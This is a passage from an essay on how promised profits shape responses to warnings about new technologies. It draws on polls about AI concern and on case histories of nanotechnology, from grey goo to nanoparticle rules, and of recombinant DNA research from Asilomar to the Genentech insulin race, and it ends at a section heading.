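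Americans have remained concerned about AI as its use has grown. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when people first saw what the technology could do. The share was still 50% in 2025. In Pew's latest figures, which Roser (2026) compares with four other surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 52% are more concerned than excited and 9% are more excited than concerned.

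Roser chose the five surveys because small changes in wording can change answers a great deal. When pollsters offered a middle option, many people took it, including 37% in Pew's survey, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were also at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it too slow and a quarter thought the pace about right (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% thought it too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar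 share wanted it to protect workers. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that the public is both hopeful and worried, which is hard to reconcile with a simple inverse relation between hope and worry.

People outside the United States feel more positive about AI. Gallup polled adults in 37 countries, and in 34 of them more people had positive than negative feelings about it (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global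 Attitudes on AI 2026*, similarly found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

These comparisons do not show that using AI makes a person worry, because a country with more users can be more worried even if its users are calmer than its non-users. In a hypothetical rich country, 60% of people use AI, and 50% of users and 70% of non-users are worried, which makes 58% overall. In a poorer country, 20% use AI, and 20% of users and 40% of non-users are worried, which makes 36% overall. Something else about the rich country, such as its labour market or its newspapers, would have to explain the difference.

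Pew's figures give more direct evidence about users, because they can be used to calculate the minimum share who have doubts. About 49% of Americans use chatbots, but only 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Even if that entire 16% used chatbots, the remaining users, two-thirds of the total, would not expect society to benefit. Similarly, 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Only 51% are non-users, so at least 12% of Americans, or nearly a quarter of users, must use chatbots and think this. The real share is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that every non-user agrees. Users may still be less worried than non-users, but using AI has not persuaded most of them that it is good for society.

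### What revenue leaves out

The best explanation for the mismatch is that revenue measures what AI companies earn, which can be very different from what the public thinks it gains. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 million a year for a system that handles claims, and employs 30 fewer clerks as a result. The AI company earns more and the insurer saves on wages, but customers may notice nothing and the clerks are worse off. Revenue can also understate the public's gains, since someone who uses a free chatbot every day may get a great deal from it and pay nothing. In both cases, we can't tell from revenue whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. The first genetically modified crops had a similar problem, because they helped farmers more visibly than shoppers.

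Even people who benefit from AI may not see that benefit as a reason to accept the risk. A skier can avoid avalanches by staying at home, but an office worker who gives up chatbots is still exposed to whatever AI does to jobs, politics or human control. The benefit is voluntary but most of the risk is not, which makes AI more like nuclear power than smoking. Starr's method would therefore go wrong here. Half of Americans use chatbots, and he might have counted that as acceptance of the danger, even though refusing to use them would hardly reduce anyone's exposure.

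The credibility effect is a rival explanation. Using a capable chatbot gives people good evidence that AI works, so it might make them more afraid of what later systems could do, which could cancel out any reassurance from the benefits. Concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat for three years, as one would expect if a demonstration raised worry and later experience both raised and lowered it. National averages can't separate the two explanations. A survey that followed the same people before and after they started using AI would be much better for this, particularly if it had separate questions about their own lives and about society.

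The polls are also better evidence of how much danger people see than of how much they would tolerate. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast gives up nothing by saying so. Support for slowing AI down might shrink considerably if people were told they would lose a useful assistant or pay $20 more a month for it. The wide support for human control therefore shows that benefits have not made the public complacent, but it does not show how hard voters would push for a rule that required them to give something up.

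If benefits make people more tolerant of AI's dangers, the effect should be strongest among people whose gains show up in AI revenue, such as investors, AI company employees and managers who have used AI to cut costs. They are too few to change the results of a national poll, but they have far more influence than most voters over whether a warning leads to a rule.

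## How promised profits can push a warning aside: nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a good case for studying how promised profits affect whether warnings are heeded, because its supporters had few sales or factories to defend. In the early 2000s people could buy some sunscreens, coatings and stain-resistant trousers made with it, while governments were calling it the next industrial revolution.

For most people in the dispute, the money at stake was public research funding. Legislators granted it because they expected industrial profits to follow, so a warning that alarmed them or their voters could lead to a laboratory losing its budget years before any company lost sales.

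### Drexler's assemblers and "grey goo"

Eric Drexler, a research affiliate at MIT when he published *Engines of Creation* (1986), called the machines that would do molecular manufacturing "assemblers". Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, tiny conveyors and arms would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and keep it away from anything else it might react with. Other machines would join the resulting parts into larger ones, so that a factory the size of a desktop printer could make objects large enough to pick up.

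Small machines would also be fast. If an arm is a millionth of the usual length and its tip moves at the usual speed, it completes a million times as many strokes per second. In letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* with an introduction by Baum (*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, 2003), Drexler reasoned that a kilogram of such machinery would therefore produce about a million times as much as a kilogram of ordinary factory machinery.

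One of the things an assembler could build is another assembler. Drexler's book asked readers to imagine one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, after which both machines do the same, and so on. The number of assemblers after *t* seconds is then

N = 2^(t/1000)

If one assembler and all its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. With unlimited raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but in a bottle of chemicals they would run out very soon. Drexler feared that someone might build replicators able to feed on whatever they found outdoors, which could then consume the living world before anyone stopped them. He called this possibility "grey goo".

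In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had sketched a worst case because he expected readers to be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers. He thought somebody would develop nanotechnology whatever anyone else did, so he asked for preparation rather than a halt. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, to promote it.

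The institute's safety guidelines came out of a 1999 workshop and cited the biologists' rules for recombinant DNA as a precedent. Under the guidelines, no replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could ensure this by making the machine depend on a fuel that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it would stop working if it escaped. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve. They were voluntary and easy to follow, since nobody had built a replicator.

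Politicians had meanwhile noticed nanotechnology's promise more than its danger. In 1992 Al Gore, then a senator, heard Drexler testify and said he could not remember a more interesting panel, according to Creative Loafing. Gore was talking about technologies that might solve problems if the country invested in them for the long term.

### Joy's essay and the trillion-dollar forecast

The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay covered genetic engineering and intelligent robots as well as nanotechnology. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarised it as a warning that these technologies could make humans an endangered species. Joy was most worried about self-replication. He told an interviewer, Walker, that releasing something that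 copies itself can do harm far beyond the scale of the original act, and that the release might be accidental.

Joy wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies, a proposal he called "relinquishment". Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. Joy's proposal was much more threatening than Drexler's to anyone hoping to raise money for nanotechnology, because Joy wanted some research to stop while Drexler wanted more of it.

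Many people were hoping to raise money for nanotechnology. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme to coordinate and enlarge federal research. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation had been preparing for it since 1997, and got agencies that rarely cooperated on research to agree on a common plan (Rip and Voß 2013, *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*). Supporters justified the initiative with talk of a third industrial revolution and trillion-dollar markets. Policy documents worldwide then repeated both claims, and governments began comparing their spending to avoid falling behind one another. By 2004, The Economist's *Small wonders* reported, the world was spending more than $8.6 billion a year on nanotechnology research, over half of it from governments.

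The usual version of the forecast was that products "incorporating nanotechnology" would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. This count is generous because it includes the full price of each product, so a $150 tennis racquet containing $2 worth of carbon nanotubes adds $150 to the total.

### Smalley says never

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, was the initiative's best-known scientific supporter. In June 1999 he told a congressional committee of a growing sense among scientists that a "golden new era" was about to begin. He had also admired Drexler, and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in the field. But in September 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that the world would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots.

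Smalley argued that the arms of a robot that places atoms would be too fat and too sticky. The robot must also control the neighbouring atoms, since they take part in the reaction, and arms made of atoms would be too fat for enough of them to fit into the space. The atom being placed might also bond to the arm and not come off.

In 2003 Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. They would handle whole reactive molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place, much as enzymes in living cells do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that living things can't make steel, silicon or most other materials that industry depends on. An assembler that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler responded that exact positioning would do much of what an enzyme does, and that a designer who got the wrong product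 could choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way.

Drexler answered Smalley's objection about fingers better than the one about chemistry. He had never proposed the fingers, but a general-purpose factory needs a large stock of dependable reactions, and for those he offered theoretical analysis and no working example. Smalley gave good reasons to think that the machine would be extremely hard to build, but not that it could never be built. He ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

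The magazine may have made the disagreement look simpler than it was. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that journalists at publications close to science but written for a wider readership recruited the two men and turned a complex set of uncertainties into two opposed views. Neither view matched that of a reader who thought some limited form of Drexler's idea might work in fifty years.

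### Were the critics protecting their budgets?

In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) argued that the hostility arose because researchers in unrelated fields had adopted the word "nanotechnology" for its glamour and formed a coalition to seek funding. He said they then tried to exclude the idea that had made the word famous because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with funding.

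Smalley had more or less admitted part of this. Drexler's open letter quotes him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and that the national initiative should go forward. Baum likewise reports that Smalley objected not only on scientific grounds but also because he believed talk of dangers threatened public support. This motive does not make his chemistry wrong.

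The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 is better evidence, because it involved people who were not defending a position in chemistry. At one stage, the bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Late in the process, Congress changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists had already achieved this. According to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade association, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The association's president called people who suspected a plot "denizens of their mom's basements".

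If Drexler's idea was nonsense, a study would presumably have shown that, and the industry could have quoted it for years. By opposing the study, the association gave up that chance to keep the topic out of the news. A more innocent explanation is that companies didn't want public money and attention going to something they considered science fiction, though that is also a worry about money.

The rival account is that chemists rejected Drexler on technical grounds, and the timing supports it, since the doubts were older than the funding. In 1995, five years before the national initiative, the chemist David Jones asked in a *Nature* book review how an assembler would find its atoms and get its power. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) suggests that doubtful feasibility may fully explain the field's slow growth. It adds, very tentatively, that Drexler's supporters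 made matters worse by courting the general public before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive of neighbouring sciences. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly believed that it had brought the newcomers a lot of money.

Technical doubt is enough to explain why few chemists ever believed in assemblers, but not why scientists who could have gone on ignoring the idea began to argue in public that it was impossible. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, writes that fear of grey goo gave mainstream researchers "a strong stimulus" to do so. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield who had no ties to Drexler's cause, took part in these debates and advised a British funding agency. He also observes that most of the details of Drexler's technical work have gone unexamined. That is odd if only the technical verdict mattered,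 though scientists seldom spend months checking a design they think is hopeless.

Drexler was competing for the same money. He wanted a coordinated American engineering programme and wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". His warning was partly a case for funding his own approach, so ignoring it also meant deciding whose research to fund. Miller recalls in *what happened to nanotechnology* that Ed Regis's 2004 profile in *Wired* portrayed Drexler as pushed out of the field he had helped to popularise. The year before the profile, Miller had noticed Drexler's absence from a conference, although the organisers had wanted him there.

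Drexler's ideas eventually got a hearing when the National Research Council, carrying out the study Congress had ordered, read its task broadly enough to include them. Its 2006 report concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speeds or error rates such machines might achieve, and it recommended experiments. Drexler and Smalley had both claimed much more than this.

By then Drexler had withdrawn part of the original warning. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that a molecular factory would work better without small self-replicating machines, so no one would have reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", although no physical law rules it out. He said the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology amid economic and strategic competition.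 That danger got far less attention than grey goo had.

### Broad for promises, narrow for risks

The idea of self-replication frightened people, but it had also helped to win support for the initiative. On the House floor in November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess praised the move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Supporters of the initiative therefore had to calm people's fears without dampening their excitement.

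Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, observed that people talking about promises attached the word "nano" to a very wide range of research, but when the subject was risk, they described the same technologies as not very revolutionary (summarised in van Lente, Coenen and colleagues, *Expansions of Nanotechnology*).

Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, collected examples of nanotechnology being presented as either new or familiar. One document behind the American initiative predicted that nanoscience would change almost every human-made object within a century. When discussing fears, other enthusiasts pointed out that car tyres have contained nanoscale carbon for decades, or that Roman glassmakers used metal nanoparticles in the fourth century. Critics tended to stress the technology's novelty when they wanted to cause alarm.

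A field can be familiar now and revolutionary later, and Sparrow accepts that a careful writer could reconcile the two descriptions. Problems arise when people apply both to the same product. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that a nanoscale version of a substance already on its chemical inventory was not a new chemical if it had the same molecular identity, regardless of particle size. A manufacturer could therefore tell investors that a powder was new because of its particle size, and correctly tell the regulator that the law treated it as an existing chemical.

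Supporters may have been guarding against public fear that was weaker than they thought. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a blog post on Rip's work, he found that nanotechnologists believed the public was much more afraid than surveys showed. Many insiders expected a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about a swarm of nanomachines, to set off a major backlash. Physics Today's *the larger world of nano* reports that some directors of research centres even worried that funding social scientists to study nanotechnology would alert people to its risks. A warning can therefore be unwelcome simply because people with money at stake expect it to be costly.

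### The warning about nanoparticles

A more modest warning had a better reception. It concerned particles already on sale or close to it, and said that a harmless material might become harmful when ground very fine. Part of the reason is geometry. For round particles,

surface area per gram = 6 / (density × diameter)

so particles a tenth as wide have ten times as much surface. A gram of titanium dioxide, the white pigment used in sunscreen, has about 7.5 square metres of surface if the particles are 200 nanometres across, and about 75 if they are 20. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) More surface means more places for chemical reactions. Size also affects where particles can go. Johansson and Boholm (2017) note that nanoparticles can pass through cell walls, and that inhaled ones can enter the bloodstream and accumulate in organs.

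Enthusiasts replied that people have always breathed such particles in soot and diesel exhaust. Sparrow points out that some of these kill thousands of city dwellers a year, and that manufactured particles may behave quite differently because they are uniform in size and shape. Shape does seem to matter, since an Edinburgh-led team found in 2008 that long, straight carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring similar to that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not.

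The British government acted early, after Prince Charles raised concerns in public. It asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. In their 2004 report, the academies judged grey goo too remote to regulate and concentrated on nanoparticles. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that factories and laboratories treat them as hazardous, and that the government fund a dedicated research centre at £5 million to £6 million a year. The government accepted much of the analysis but declined to fund the centre.

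Safety research grew elsewhere, from a low base. *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016) reports that American spending on it rose from $34.8 million in fiscal year 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, a little over 5% of the $1.7 billion in federal nanotechnology spending that year. The European Union's research programme for 2002 to 2006 spent €28 million of its €1.4 billion for nanotechnology on risk, or 2%. There is no correct percentage, but these are small sums for finding out whether a whole class of materials is safe. When a news series criticised the balance in 2010, the office that coordinates the American initiative answered that "essentially theoretical risk" should be weighed against better products, growth and jobs, although the jobs were also largely theoretical.

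Regulators also needed to know what companies were making, and at first they asked for voluntary reports. This produced poor results compared with France's later compulsory reporting.

| Scheme | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2006–2008 | Voluntary | 13 submissions in two years |
| United States, 2008–2009 | Voluntary | About 30 companies, reporting on some 130 materials; only 4 agreed to in-depth testing |
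| France, from 2013 | Compulsory | More than 3,000 declarations in the first year |

The French count includes importers and distributors, so it exaggerates the contrast. Still, the American agency itself estimated that companies had failed to report about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. Most of them could have filled in a form easily, but they would have given up secrecy and perhaps led people to associate nanotechnology with risk. Some companies did go further. The chemical maker DuPont, for example, worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense to develop a framework for assessing the risks of nanomaterials.

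Europe later adopted binding rules. A 2009 regulation required cosmetics makers to notify the authorities about most nanomaterials before sale and, from 2013, to print "nano" beside their names in the ingredients list. Since 2020 the EU's general chemicals law has required specific safety data on nanoscale forms. The United States introduced a compulsory one-time report in 2017 but otherwise relied on existing laws. Bosso thinks fundamental reform is unlikely there without a perceived crisis.

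The particle warning therefore reached the fourth step, a binding rule, which the replicator warning never did. One reason is better evidence, since toxicologists can test nanotubes but nobody can test an assembler. Another is that people who expected large profits found the particle warning useful. Many of them believed that genetically modified food had failed in Europe because its makers neglected public concern, and safety research was a fairly cheap way to avoid the same failure. Promised profits seem to have helped a warning that could be addressed with tests and labels, as long as these cost little, and harmed one that made the whole field sound dangerous.

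### After the boom

The revenue did not arrive in the form promoters had advertised. Rip and Voß write that major innovations were slow to come and that venture capitalists began to withdraw after the enthusiasm of the early and mid-2000s. Useful products did appear, including dirt-repellent textiles and reinforced tyres, but their makers mostly sold them as textiles and tyres rather than as nanotechnology. In a 2012 document, the European Commission put the world market for nanomaterials at about €20 billion a year. Most of the tonnage was carbon black, an ingredient long used in tyres. The document also cited a forecast of €2 trillion by 2015 for products that used nanotechnology in some way, so the apparent size of the boom could vary a hundredfold depending on the definition.

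Jones had expected the name "nanotechnology" to fade and the sciences it covered to continue, as they had before anyone used it. Rules on nanoparticles could stay in force after the name faded because they apply to particles of a certain size, whatever a company calls its business. A sunscreen maker in Europe still has to follow them.

Molecular manufacturing had nothing comparable to keep it on the agenda. After the boom ended, scientists had less reason to fear losing grants if they talked about replicators, but few used that freedom to discuss the danger. The forecasts had helped make powerful nanomachines sound plausible, and once investors lost interest, hardly anyone still thought the danger was worth arguing about, although the Foresight guidelines for building replicators are still available.

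## Rules written before an industry existed: recombinant DNA

The biologists who first joined DNA from different organisms wrote safety rules before anyone had sold a product of their work. They paused some of their experiments in 1974, agreed on precautions in 1975 and had federal rules by 1976, without an accident prompting them. This is the strongest case for acting early, and advocates of early rules for other technologies often cite it. But commercial interest began earlier than is usually said, and the federal rules were much weaker by 1982, when the first product went on sale.

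### A telephone call in 1971

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, planned to put the virus's genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that is easy to grow and lives in the human gut. She would attach them to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.

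Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. He telephoned Berg on June 28, 1971, to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson wrote partly as a participant, since he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975 and administered the rules that followed.

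Pollack had no evidence that the experiment would hurt anyone. Early polio vaccine had accidentally contained SV40, and the available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. Berg at first saw no real danger. But other scientists shared Pollack's worry, and by the end of the year, about six months after the warning, Berg had voluntarily put off that part of the work.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Mertz lost a good deal through her restraint. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it readily join. She used it to attach SV40 genes to a plasmid, then destroyed the result in a steriliser instead of putting it into bacteria. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF)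 successfully used the same method on plasmids that contained no virus, and they became the legal inventors of gene cloning.

Other scientists were less willing to let competitors get ahead. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, demanded samples of some hybrid viruses from Andrew Lewis, a young NIH researcher. Lewis wanted anyone who received them to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions. The NIH eventually agreed to require a signed memorandum. Nobody was selling anything, but Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers still did not honor the agreement.

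Expected benefits could also make a danger tolerable before any products existed. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that cancer researchers should accept some risk. If five or ten people died, he said, "this might be a small price" for the lives a cure would save. Watson replied that the dead might include people who had nothing to do with the experiments.

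### The moratorium and the meeting at Asilomar

Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973 how easily EcoRI could splice DNA from different sources. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The next morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The signatories also urged caution in cloning animal DNA and asked the NIH to write guidelines.

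Every laboratory seems to have complied despite some disagreement, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study of the episode's possible lessons for people who work on risks from AI. The request was unusually easy to follow because it covered a narrow set of experiments, came from the field's most eminent members, and was meant to last only until a conference early the next year. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions.

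About 150 people met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and 16 were journalists. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. He also warned that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They were not especially well qualified to judge the danger. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of one working group had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and the members sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, said in an interview that most early researchers in the field had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and didn't know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves (quoted in Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions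 When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Their ignorance was a good reason for caution, but it also made them likely to misjudge which experiments were dangerous.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what could happen legally if somebody fell ill. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, went through negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, had already worried aloud about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". The participants therefore had a self-interested reason to write strict rules for themselves, because they wanted to protect their freedom from outside control.

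The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. The next morning the participants agreed by a large majority that work should resume with safeguards, then approved the whole text with only four or five votes against. A day later, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The people at Asilomar believed in the danger of recombinant DNA without evidence of its commercial success. The experiments had worked, and those who received the warning were best able to understand what that meant.

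### Matching containment to risk

The NIH guidelines of mid-1976 required more protection for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, had four levels, from P1, ordinary good practice at an open bench, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks where workers showered before leaving. Biological containment meant using organisms that would die if they escaped, an idea that the British molecular biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar. Level EK1 used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 used a strain so weakened that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this in tests on animals or people.

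The two kinds of protection multiply:

expected survivors = bacteria in the culture × share that escape × share that survive outside

A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria. If one in a thousand escaped from an ordinary laboratory, a billion would get out, and about ten of those would survive if the strain met the EK2 standard. If better equipment cut the share that escaped to one in a million, the expected number of survivors would fall to 0.01. Biologists could therefore compensate for a less secure laboratory by using a weaker strain, and the guidelines let them do so for the riskiest permitted work.

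| Source of random DNA fragments | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Rats, mice and other mammals except primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Highly dangerous disease organisms | Forbidden |

The order reflects a guess that the DNA of our closest relatives is the most likely to contain hidden viruses that can infect us. Nobody had measured this. Fredrickson points out that the scientists lacked the knowledge to rank the hazards and restricted the experiments that could have supplied it.

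The rules were binding because researchers depended on federal money. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who sat on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, explains in the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir that most research funding in the 1970s was federal, chiefly from the NIH and the National Science Foundation. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. The NIH did use its power over funding after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980. It penalised him on his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

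By then, Pollack's warning had led to a binding rule and a changed design, as biologists were breeding crippled bacteria in response. But the NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding funding, so a company that paid for its own experiments was free to ignore them.

### The patent

The commercial possibilities of recombinant DNA were already familiar at Stanford before Asilomar, though people often remember the meeting as one of scientists with nothing to sell. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department, proposed using bacteria to manufacture human hormones. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and in May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that such methods might one day yield large supplies of insulin.

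Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read the article and went to see Cohen. Cohen hesitated, then accepted his argument that universities should not leave all the financial benefits of their research to private industry. On June 24, 1974, Cohen formally described the invention to the university, a month before *Science* printed the letter in which he asked other scientists to postpone some experiments. Stanford filed its patent application in November, three months before Asilomar.

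Few people at the Asilomar meeting knew that Stanford was seeking a patent on Cohen and Boyer's work. Berg knew because Reimers had approached both him and Cohen in 1974, and Berg had expressed reservations about patenting academic work. Morrow wrote to Berg in January 1975, and in a separate letter asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. Morrow and Robert Helling, another of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, had both refused to sign away their claims to be inventors. Two weeks before the meeting, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that other scientists might question the university's motives, since it was seeking a patent while advising them to "go slow". According to Yi, Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. At Asilomar, Helling asked Cohen about the patent, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

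Companies also sent people to the meeting. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) mentions company representatives among the participants, and the list that Fredrickson printed includes scientists from General Electric and three drug companies, Merck, G. D. Searle and Lepetit. None of these companies had a product to defend, but they wanted to find out whether there might be one.

The patent probably doesn't explain Cohen's vote against the final statement, since Watson and Lederberg also voted against it and had no share in the patent. Cohen said he objected because he had not seen the wording, and he had told Stanford's lawyer a month earlier that he would take no personal gain. A stronger criticism is that the patent plans were kept secret from the participants. They were deciding how much to trust one another's judgment of risk, and some of them would have wanted to know that a university hoped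 to earn money from the technique, though there is no sign that they would have written different rules.

Stanford later presented the patent as a safety measure. At a symposium in June 1976, Cohen said that the university would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines, which would have extended them to companies. Reimers had privately conceded that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists, not patent rights. Yi finds little evidence that patenting controlled anyone's behaviour. The patent could hardly have done so in the 1970s, because the patent office did not issue it until December 1980. It eventually earned the two universities about $255 million.

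### The insulin race

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976. Their first big target was human insulin, because diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. The company began with $100,000 from the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, which it spent on experiments in Boyer's university laboratory. It had two academic rivals, Howard Goodman's group at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard.

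Goodman's group broke the rules first. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. He thought the NIH had cleared the plasmid, but the agency had only "approved" it and had not yet "certified" it for use. The group discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones for another month, and showed that one of them contained the insulin gene, before destroying them. The group then published an experiment with a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the work was finished. Some scientists suspected that the experiment had not happened as described.

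The breach probably endangered nobody, since the NIH certified pBR322 later that year, but it shows how little the guidelines mattered when scientists were racing each other. Janet Hopson, who spent 95 days observing Boyer's laboratory in this period, wrote that among the young scientists there it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". David Martin, a UCSF scientist, blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". That may be partly right, but money seems to have intensified an existing rivalry. The researchers who ignored Lewis's memorandum a few years earlier had behaved in much the same way when only scientific priority was at stake.

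Genentech worked around the guidelines by building an insulin gene from scratch. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, which was scarce and awkward to work in. Boyer had also seen how a breach of the guidelines could harm a project. So in February 1977 he hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make the synthetic gene. The guidelines were strictest about unknown fragments of animal DNA, which a synthetic gene doesn't contain. Riggs later said that the safety controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

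The team first tried the method on somatostatin, a much smaller hormone, and announced success in December 1977. By September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract. Gilbert's group had taken its materials to Porton Down, a British biological warfare establishment with a P4 laboratory, but cloned only the rat gene there.

Whether Genentech heeded the warning or evaded it depends on the danger in question. The rules existed mainly because animal DNA might contain hidden viruses, and assembling a gene from known parts removes that danger completely. In this respect the rule worked well, because it pushed a company towards a safer design. But synthetic genes did nothing about harm from the hormone itself. Peterson lists among the feared hazards that bacteria carrying a gene for a human protein might get into people and provoke their immune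 systems into attacking the natural version, and a synthetic insulin gene would carry the same risk as a natural one.

Yi also concludes that someone else might have won without Asilomar. The guidelines slowed the groups that were cloning natural genes and left a route open to the one group that was not. An early safety rule can therefore create commercial winners, who have reason to be fairly content with it.

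### The bills that failed

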